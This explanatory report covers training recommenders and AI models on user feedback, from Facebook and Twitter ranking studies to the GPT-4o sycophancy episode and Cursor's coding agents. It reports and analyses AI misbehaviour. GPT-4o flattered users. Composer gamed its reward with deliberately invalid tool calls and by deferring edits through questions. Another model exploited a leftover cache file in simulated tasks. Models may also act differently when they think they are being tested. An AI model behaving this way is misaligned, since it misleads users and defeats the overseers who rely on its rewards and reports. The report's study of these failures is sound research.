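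Facebook's measurements showed that the new ranking had little effect on how people felt. In a 2018 comparison with users who kept the old ranking, the number who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading too much into null results like these, because an experiment on individual readers can't show how publishers changed what they wrote to suit the new ranking. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

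### What Twitter users said they wanted

These companies compared one ranking with another and mostly looked at what people did next. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked people directly about the tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, they collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, the feed that the person's own choices would have produced without the ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

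| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking, compared with the newest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Ranking tweets by engagement makes people use Twitter far more. A group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. People in the audit said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, so engagement is a somewhat useful signal, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

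Which reaction a system trains on makes a large difference. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked participants about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the participants' own.

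Participants' likes and reposts agreed with their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual reactions comes from only 149 people.

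### Why people choose what they don't value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform that trusts what people do over what they say, as economists often do, can misjudge what its users want even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

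In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability $q$. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, and then the user goes on to the next item whatever the thoughtful self wants. While the thoughtful self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The expected session is then

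$$\text{items}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net value}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the period when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the items they watch after they would rather have left. If the net value is below zero, the thoughtful self sees this coming and the user doesn't visit at all. With $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=1$, the results are:

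| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that measures session length records a session of 15 items whether the user gains nothing or gains 7.5. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions get steadily longer until the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if nothing else changes, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

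They allow that compelling content can be good for users. If items that are harder to put down are also more valuable, session length and the user's benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether it has passed that point, so it needs other evidence, such as survey answers.

### Surveys are sparse and biased too

Surveys have a clear advantage over clicks, likes and complaint buttons because the platform can choose at random whom to ask, whereas a small share of very active users produces most of the other signals. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models to predict how people would answer survey questions about individual items.

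The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so its predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. The wording of the question also matters a lot. Several participants said that they rarely got ratings below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from mediocre ones. A company can also choose a question that gets the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

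People's considered answers are biased too. Milli and colleagues took roughly 20 tweets for each participant and picked the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so a better feed may be possible.

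Surveys seem to improve ranking when they supplement behavioural data. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time", which cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a model trained on surveys about short videos. Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta still lists sparse data and bias among the unsolved problems.

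A platform can also change what it rewards without asking its users anything. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

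Chatbots such as ChatGPT also let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company trained on those votes.

OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. For each one, it trained the model first on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These signals reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. Their relative weights determined how the trained model behaved.

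The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them in order to please them. Users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

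A small change in weights can have this effect because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, even if the margin is narrow. For example, if somebody asks about a bad business plan, a frank answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up 20 per cent of the reward, the frank answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer gets 0.72 and the frank one 0.68. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

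Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users in a later A/B test also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were not looking for sycophancy in particular and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because the users who had tried it were positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

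The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company was sure something had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

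### Why the A/B test missed it

OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The update had trained the model partly on votes, so the test mostly checked whether training had raised approval. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on it. Google could have made the same mistake by judging a change to its click model only by the number of clicks.

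The feedback also came too early to reveal this kind of fault. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user might upvote praise for a business plan on the day, but if the business fails months later, the user won't go back to change the vote.

Averages can hide the worst cases as well. If flattery pleased people in 98 conversations out of 100 and encouraged a rash decision in the other two, the approval rate would still go up. Those two people might even have voted for the answer. OpenAI's standard tests could have caught this, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

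OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results are good, and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube's and Facebook's experience suggests that the last change will be the hardest, because satisfaction over months is difficult to measure and even harder to attribute to a single answer.

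The case is strong evidence that a company can train on approval, test for approval and miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about how much the votes contributed to the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in the vote signal and compare them on a test that involved no votes. Its account gives no results from such a comparison.

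### Can the user judge the work?

An agent often leaves better evidence of its value to the user than a chatbot or a video does. Developers can check whether a program passes its tests and whether a code change is still in place a month later. These are facts about the work, whereas a thumbs-up is an opinion of it. But they are still proxies, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that the designers did not intend and users do not want. Cursor has caught its coding model Composer doing it.

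Many tasks have no tests, and then the main signal is whether the user accepts the result. Accepting work is different from checking it. Suppose an agent does a task correctly with probability $s$, and the user notices a fault, if there is one, with probability $d$. If the user accepts everything in which they notice no fault, the acceptance rate is

$$1-(1-s)\,d.$$

Training on acceptance therefore reduces the number of faults that users notice. It can do this by making the work better, which raises $s$, or by making the faults harder to see, which lowers $d$. For example, one version of an agent might get 80 per cent of tasks right, with users noticing 90 per cent of its mistakes. Another might get 70 per cent right, with users noticing 30 per cent of its mistakes. The better agent has an acceptance rate of 82 per cent and the worse one has 91 per cent, so training on acceptance favours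 the worse one.

Approval misleads most when the user can't judge the result. Under the same formula, an improvement of 10 percentage points in correctness raises acceptance by 9 points if users notice 90 per cent of faults, but by only half a point if they notice 5 per cent. At the lower rate, almost anything else, such as a confident summary or a friendly tone, could affect acceptance more than correctness does. A cook can tell whether a recipe worked, and an experienced programmer can read a short change to familiar code, but someone who asks for a contract, a tax return or a translation into a language they don't speak usually can't check the result, which is often why they asked. People who want personal advice are in a similar position, and OpenAI says it had not realised how many of them were using ChatGPT for this.

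Long use of an agent may make the problem worse. People who saw bad ads learned to ignore ads, and Google eventually lost clicks, which gave it a reason to investigate. People who use a confident agent may instead learn to trust it and check less. If an agent gets 80 per cent of tasks right and its users go from noticing 60 per cent of the faults to noticing 30 per cent, acceptance rises from 88 to 94 per cent because more faults get through.

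A company can limit this by giving approval more weight when the user could judge the work, for example by running a program before accepting it. It can also pay experts to check a random sample of accepted work. If it trains on the experts' verdicts as well, it should hold some out of training and use those to decide on releases, as YouTube holds out some of its survey answers. The GPT-4o testers' doubts, which OpenAI had before the release, were a similar judgement made independently of the votes.

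## What have coding and shopping assistants trained on live use shown?

Several companies have trained coding and shopping assistants on their own users' behaviour, and their published results are a first test of the lessons from advertising. Most of these assistants write code, because editors can record whether a programmer accepts, changes or deletes it. The coding tasks range from finishing a line, which a programmer can judge in a second, to changing a whole program.

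### When to suggest an edit

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and makes it when they press the Tab key. (The editor is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab on users' reactions. The model runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day.

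Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted gains 0.15 on average and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so a model that maximises the reward shows the first and withholds the second. If rejections carried no penalty, the model would gain by suggesting something every time.

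More generally, if an accepted suggestion adds $a$ to the reward and a rejected one subtracts $b$, the break-even probability of acceptance is $b/(a+b)$. Setting it at 25 per cent means that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones elsewhere in the code.

The training method is a policy gradient, like the one YouTube used for its recommender. It needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because data from an older model is hard to correct for the difference between the two. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and runs the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

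Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$) and rejected far fewer, which is an improvement for anyone who finds bad suggestions annoying. But if the system had simply withheld 21 per cent of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27 per cent ($1/0.79=1.27$). Most of the gain could therefore have come from withholding unwanted suggestions, without any improvement in the code suggested.

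A rival product got similar results without training on live reactions. GitHub trained the model behind its Copilot assistant's "next edit suggestions" on editing sessions recorded by volunteers among its staff, then by reinforcement learning with a large language model as the grader. Ordinary users came in only at the end, in A/B tests against the version then in use:

| Model (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, from the two combined |
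|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The products and their users differ, so the table can't show which method is better. But it does show that Tab's drop in suggestions and rise in acceptance rate don't prove that live training was necessary.

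Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* (February 2026) argues that acceptance rate is the wrong target, because a company can raise it by having its model suggest only obvious code. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and trained for the amount of code that users accept. It reports 54 per cent more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* also counts characters that users accept and then keep, which is a stricter test than acceptance alone.

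Cognition also found that some users called a model too aggressive while others said it was not bold enough. It now lets each user choose how aggressive the model is. In terms of Cursor's reward, people disagree about how many useless suggestions they would accept to get one useful one, and a model trained on everyone's combined reactions learns a single ratio for all of them.

Like a greedy ad system, Tab learns nothing from suggestions it doesn't show. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that a policy-gradient method needs some randomness in the model's actions, but they don't report how often Tab shows a suggestion that it predicts the user will reject.

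### Learning from what the user wrote instead

A user's rejection of a suggestion doesn't show what the right one would have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each interaction by training on the code the user ended up with. The system learns from users of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that more than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud use daily, each making about 273 completion requests a day.

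For each request, the system stores the code above and below the cursor. If the assistant suggests a total without tax for a function that adds up prices, the programmer might rewrite it to include tax and move on to another file. The system then treats whatever is between the two stored blocks as the right answer. Because the programmer may have written twenty lines, a larger language model cuts the text down to the single step that would have helped at the time. Further checks remove broken code and passwords. The assistant then trains to predict the remaining text from the code around it.

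Corrected functions should stay useful as examples longer than reactions do, because a reaction applies to one suggestion by one version of the model, while a corrected function is a reasonable answer whichever version made the first attempt.

The share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months. Among users outside the company, the share was 37.6 per cent with the new model and 25.0 per cent with one trained on ordinary data. These are the largest gains that any of these companies has reported in full. However, the first is a monthly trend without a control group, and the team kept changing how it prepared the data during that period. For the comparison among outside users, Dong and colleagues don't say how they assigned users to models.

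Within Tencent, the share of all code that the assistant wrote rose from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. This was an increase of only 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the acceptance rate, so the new model may have made fewer or shorter suggestions.

Echo's data also contains a feedback loop. The assistant writes more than a third of the code, and any suggestion that a user accepts and leaves unchanged becomes a "right answer" for the next round. Dong and colleagues raise the related concern that the code a user leaves behind may be a quick compromise instead of a good solution.

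They also included training examples with an empty answer, because sometimes the right response is to suggest nothing. Too many of these made the model suggest code too rarely. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture was one empty answer for every ten with code.

Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* gives a different cause for the same tendency to suggest too little. Its Qoder NEXT model suggests several edits in a row and retrains every 24 hours on what users accept, change or reject. Suppose the model proposes to update a customer's record, delete it and print a message, but the user wanted to save the record instead of deleting it. Penalising the whole sequence also makes the model less likely to suggest the two correct steps, and after many such cases it suggests little at all. Alibaba therefore trains only on the first step where the accepted and rejected sequences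 differ. The company reports a 65 per cent higher acceptance rate but doesn't say how it measured this.

Outsiders can hardly check any of these results, because the method needs a product with many users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Cursor's approach with open software, but had a language model score the suggestions because RLinf lacked the users. A small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than the score of a model in the same family with about 20 times as many weights. The same kind of score served as both the reward and the test, so the result shows that training raised the reward, but not whether programmers would have agreed with the scores.

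### A shopping assistant that learns from purchases and complaints

A conversation with a shopping assistant lasts longer than a code suggestion and provides two kinds of evidence. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used both to train a model with 8 billion weights on logs from Jingyan, the assistant of the Chinese online shop JD.com. Conversations that ended in a purchase averaged about two exchanges.

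The first signal is the purchase. The model reads the conversation and ranks the products a search returned. Its reward depends on how high it ranked the item the customer bought. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 if the item is missing from the top ten.

The second signal is the customer's next message. A message such as "Only ones that can be delivered today" shows what was wrong with the previous reply, but it comes too late to improve that reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the same model as both student and teacher. The student writes the reply without seeing the later message, while the teacher sees it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, so one short complaint provides a correction for each token of the reply.

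| Training | Score for ranking the purchased item | Replies that resolved the customer's problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 0.639 | 56.8% |
| Next messages only | 0.442 | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then next messages | 0.651 | 60.2% |

Training on purchases improved the model's recommendations but did little for its replies, while training on the messages improved its replies without changing the ranking. An assistant trained only on purchases would have missed most of what customers were complaining about.

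All of this work used stored logs, with no live test and no regular updates. The ranking test covers only conversations that ended in a purchase, and the old assistant had influenced what those customers bought. A model that agrees with the old assistant therefore has an advantage over one that would have recommended something better. Customers may also return what they buy, as Taobao's engineers found.

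The measure of resolved problems is weaker still, because the language model that picked out the complaints also judged the new replies. In one of the paper's examples, a customer insists on an outfit that can arrive the same day. The original assistant had offered NASA and Playboy sets marked as arriving the next day. The trained model also recommended NASA and Playboy sets but said they came from channels offering 30-minute delivery, and the judge counted the problem as solved. If these were the same products, the model had learned to say what the customer wanted to hear, and a customer whose outfit didn't arrive that day would not have considered the problem solved.

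### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs at a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company was releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if tests show that it hasn't become worse. Even data this fresh is noisy, so each training step needs a great deal of it.

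An A/B test on the version called Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Every change is an improvement, but the first two are small. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or test length, and they don't say how long an edit has to stay in place to count. The faster replies may explain some of the drop in complaints.

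An agent can also raise the survival rate of its edits by avoiding edits on hard requests, as Composer's history illustrates. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests are easy, with 90 per cent of the edits surviving, and 40 are hard, with 50 per cent surviving. The survival rate is then 74 per cent. If the agent makes no edit on half of the hard requests, the rate rises to 80 per cent, but users get 64 lasting edits instead of 74. The published test results don't include how often the agent made an edit, so readers can't rule out that it avoided hard ones. The fall in complaints is some evidence against this, because people who ask for an edit and don't get one tend to object.

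### Two ways to escape a penalty

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to do less than users wanted. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests the agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

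The agent can learn this behaviour without any reward for broken calls. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, while an example discarded for a broken call changes nothing. The probabilities of all the agent's possible actions add up to 1, so as genuine attempts become less likely, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but doesn't say how it discovered them.

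In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This exploit was subtler because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor says that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and that the share of requests that led to an edit would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in.

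Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but it favours making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. The break-even probability is $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the reward for an accepted edit and $b$ is the penalty for a rejected one. A reward that penalised rejected edits but gave nothing for accepted ones would make $a$ 0 and raise the break-even probability to 100 per cent, so asking a question would score better than any edit that might be rejected. Cursor hasn't published its actual formula. Its staff noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

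### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor admits that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a mistake. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with than in a simulated task, where it just earns a higher score, because real users who wanted working code will complain and so effectively report the problem.

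The argument has some merit, because cheats that depend on a flaw in a simulated task are useless on a real one. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. A user who wants a new feature has no such file. Training on real work also removes the difference between how a model behaves in a simulation and in production. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently there.

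Cursor's cases support the argument less well. Its monitoring caught the increase in clarifying questions, and the published account doesn't mention any user reporting it. Most people who get a reasonable question answer it, and no single user can see that the agent is asking more questions than it did last month. Monitoring tools also caught the cheating in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks. So training on live use and training on simulated tasks both needed somebody to watch the model's behaviour as well as its score.

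Users can expose only the failures they notice in time. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but many faults in agents' code are not noticed for weeks.

Users may never complain about some harms. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built websites with and without coding agents. The agents raised accuracy on the first task but left users with a poorer understanding of their own code. When these users then extended their websites without an agent, they did no better than the people who had built theirs without one. They still preferred working with the agents. Training on their satisfaction would therefore have reinforced the habits that left them less able to maintain their code, much as ChatGPT users' votes favoured flattery in April 2025.

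Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Both exploits they describe came from a reward that failed to capture this.

### What the newer models learn from

Live user reactions play a smaller part in Cursor's later accounts of its training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that copy the product as closely as possible. Cursor attributes the gains of Composer 2.5 to harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and written hints at the points where the model went wrong. These hints work like the customer's next message in the shopping study, except that Cursor supplies them.

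In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a 2026 conference talk, Robinson described users' role at Cursor as an outer loop. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, comments and choices in A/B tests show the company where its models are weak. Staff then build tests and practice tasks for those weaknesses, and the training reward comes from the tasks. Cursor may still update its models between releases using live reactions, but these accounts don't attribute the main improvements to that training.

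Simulated tasks have a technical advantage that helps explain this. The model can attempt the same task several times, and training compares the attempts, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. A real user sees one attempt and reacts once, and a rejection may mean only that the request was hard. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The case for live training is therefore stronger the more an agent's quality depends on understanding what its user wants.

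A company could measure that by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on live reactions and the other on simulated tasks, and comparing them over several months on work that neither set of rewards had graded. None of these companies has published such a comparison. Their reports describe their own products, and a company has little reason to report versions that failed. GitHub, however, says it tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the model it had released in May.

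Cursor expects its agents to work longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. A Tencent developer's 273 requests a day give the assistant as many chances to learn, whereas an agent that reported back every three hours would get two or three judgments from the same developer in a working day.

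## How does a stream of finished tasks differ from a stream of clicks?

An agent produces far fewer results than an ad system, and each result depends on hundreds of decisions, while a click depends on one. Training on a result can change how the agent does unrelated work, and some users may supply false results on purpose. Advertising systems have some version of each of these problems.

### How many results does it take to detect an improvement?

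Even if two versions are equally good, an A/B test will usually show some gap between them by chance. With $n$ results in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical size of that gap, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. Most companies accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$. For that, $\delta$ must be about $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors, which gives the rule of thumb that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe:

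$$n\approx\frac{2\times2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a yes-or-no result with probability $p$, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$.

| Measure | Change to detect | Results needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate of 5% | 1% relative gain, to 5.05% | 3,040,000 showings |
| Task success of 60% | 1% relative gain, to 60.6% | 107,000 tasks |
| Task success of 60% | One point, to 61% | 38,400 tasks |
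| Task success of 60% | Five points, to 65% | 1,540 tasks |

A task result carries more information than an ad showing, because tasks succeed far more often than ads get clicked. Detecting the same relative gain takes 28 times as many showings as tasks. Ad systems make up for this with volume. A search engine with a billion showings a day could fill both test groups in about nine minutes.

A company whose agent handles 100,000 tasks a day could detect a one-point gain within a day, but only in the average across all kinds of work. If one task in 1,000 is a payroll migration, detecting the same gain on payroll migrations alone would take 768 days. A firm that gives the agent 500 tasks a month would need almost 13 years to detect a one-point gain in its own results. In one month, it could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

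These figures assume that all results are independent, but results from the same developer are not. If each developer contributes 20 tasks and the results within each developer's set have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 2.9 times as many tasks, or about 111,000 per group, to detect a one-point gain.

Small tests can also mislead. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors bought something on one web page and 12 of 75 on another. The report announced a statistically significant improvement of 337 per cent. They calculate that the test had about a 3 per cent chance of detecting a realistic gain, and that a significant result from such a test has a 63 per cent risk of being false.

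The firm with 500 tasks a month would be in the same position. With 250 tasks per group, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of detecting a real one-point gain. If a third of the changes it tries are real gains of that size, about 55 per cent of its significant "improvements" will be useless changes that passed the test by chance. The real gains that pass will look far larger than they are, because only an apparent gain of at least 8.6 points counts as significant. Training on so few results would be affected by the same noise, so an agent that learned only from one small customer would largely learn patterns that arose by chance.

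Measuring value in money makes the problem worse, because a few customers account for most of the variation. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The standard deviation of a customer's spending was often ten times the average. In half of the experiments, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. At that level of variation, detecting a 1 per cent change in average spending takes 16 million customers per group. An agent's value to a firm may be similarly uneven if one prevented outage is worth more than a year of small fixes.

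How much this matters depends on how large the improvements are. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to mature web products typically move results by less than 1 per cent. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko had claimed, based on 919 visits, that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55 per cent. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each and found gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them statistically significant. Agents are much less mature, and a new version may gain five percentage points on some kinds of work, which a company can detect with about 1,500 tasks per group. As agents improve, the remaining gains will probably shrink, and detecting them will take more tasks.

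### Last clicks and real effects

Even a reliable measurement of an agent's success rate doesn't show which of its decisions to change. Working out which of many earlier steps caused a result is called credit assignment. Advertisers face a smaller version of this problem when a customer sees several ads before buying.

Suppose someone sees an ad for hiking boots on a news site, and a week later searches for the brand by name, clicks the top ad and buys a pair. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (Diemert, Meynet and colleagues, 2017) describes the industry standard at the time as giving all the credit to the last click in the 30 days before the purchase. Under this rule, the search ad gets all the credit, even though the customer already knew the brand and would probably have found the shop without it.

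A system that trains on these credits learns to chase them. Diemert and colleagues found that a bidding model trained on last clicks bid far too much for people who had just clicked an ad, since such people often click again before they buy. Their alternative multiplies each bid by

$$1-e^{-\lambda\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is now the time since the person's last click. They estimated $\lambda$ at about $6.25\times10^{-6}$ per second. The bid therefore falls to 2 per cent of its normal value an hour after a click, and recovers to 42 per cent after a day and 98 per cent after a week. In a live test, a gentler version raised the company's measure of long-term value to advertisers by 5.5 per cent and showed people fewer ads, although short-term revenue fell. But this model still predicts which ad will get the credit, not which ad caused the purchase.

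To measure what an ad causes, a company can withhold it from some people at random. Suppose 100,000 people are eligible to see an ad and 1,000 of them buy, while 900 buy in an equally large group that never sees it. The ad caused about 100 purchases, even if the last-click rule credits it with 400. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that such a test counts all purchases of the product, wherever they happen, so a shop that takes a sale from a rival gets no credit for it. But chance variation is large enough here that the true effect could be anywhere from about 15 to 185 purchases. The advertiser also loses the sales it would have made to the people who didn't see the ad.

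Advertisers therefore run some experiments and use them to correct cheaper measures. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 randomised ad tests at Meta to predict the effects of untested campaigns. The model explained 88 per cent of the variation in effects per dollar between campaigns, while last-click counts explained 19 per cent. It needed many experiments, and explained only 37 per cent when trained on 50. Its result also fell by 21 percentage points when it had to predict campaigns from a year missing from its training data, so advertisers have to keep running experiments. The model improved decisions by less than these figures suggest. When used to choose which campaigns to keep, it disagreed with the experiments in 8 to 12 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for last-click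 counts.

Amazon uses a similar method to divide credit among the ads that one customer saw. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who sees a brand ad, then a product ad, and buys. The last-touch rule gives all the credit to the product ad, while a machine-learning model gives 0.3 to the brand ad and 0.7 to the product ad. Past experiments show that a mixture of 60 per cent last-touch and 40 per cent model best predicts real effects, so the brand ad gets 0.12 and the product ad 0.88. Without experiments, even sophisticated models do badly. The paper cites research on almost 2,000 Meta campaigns in which such models misjudged the effects by 488 to 948 per cent.

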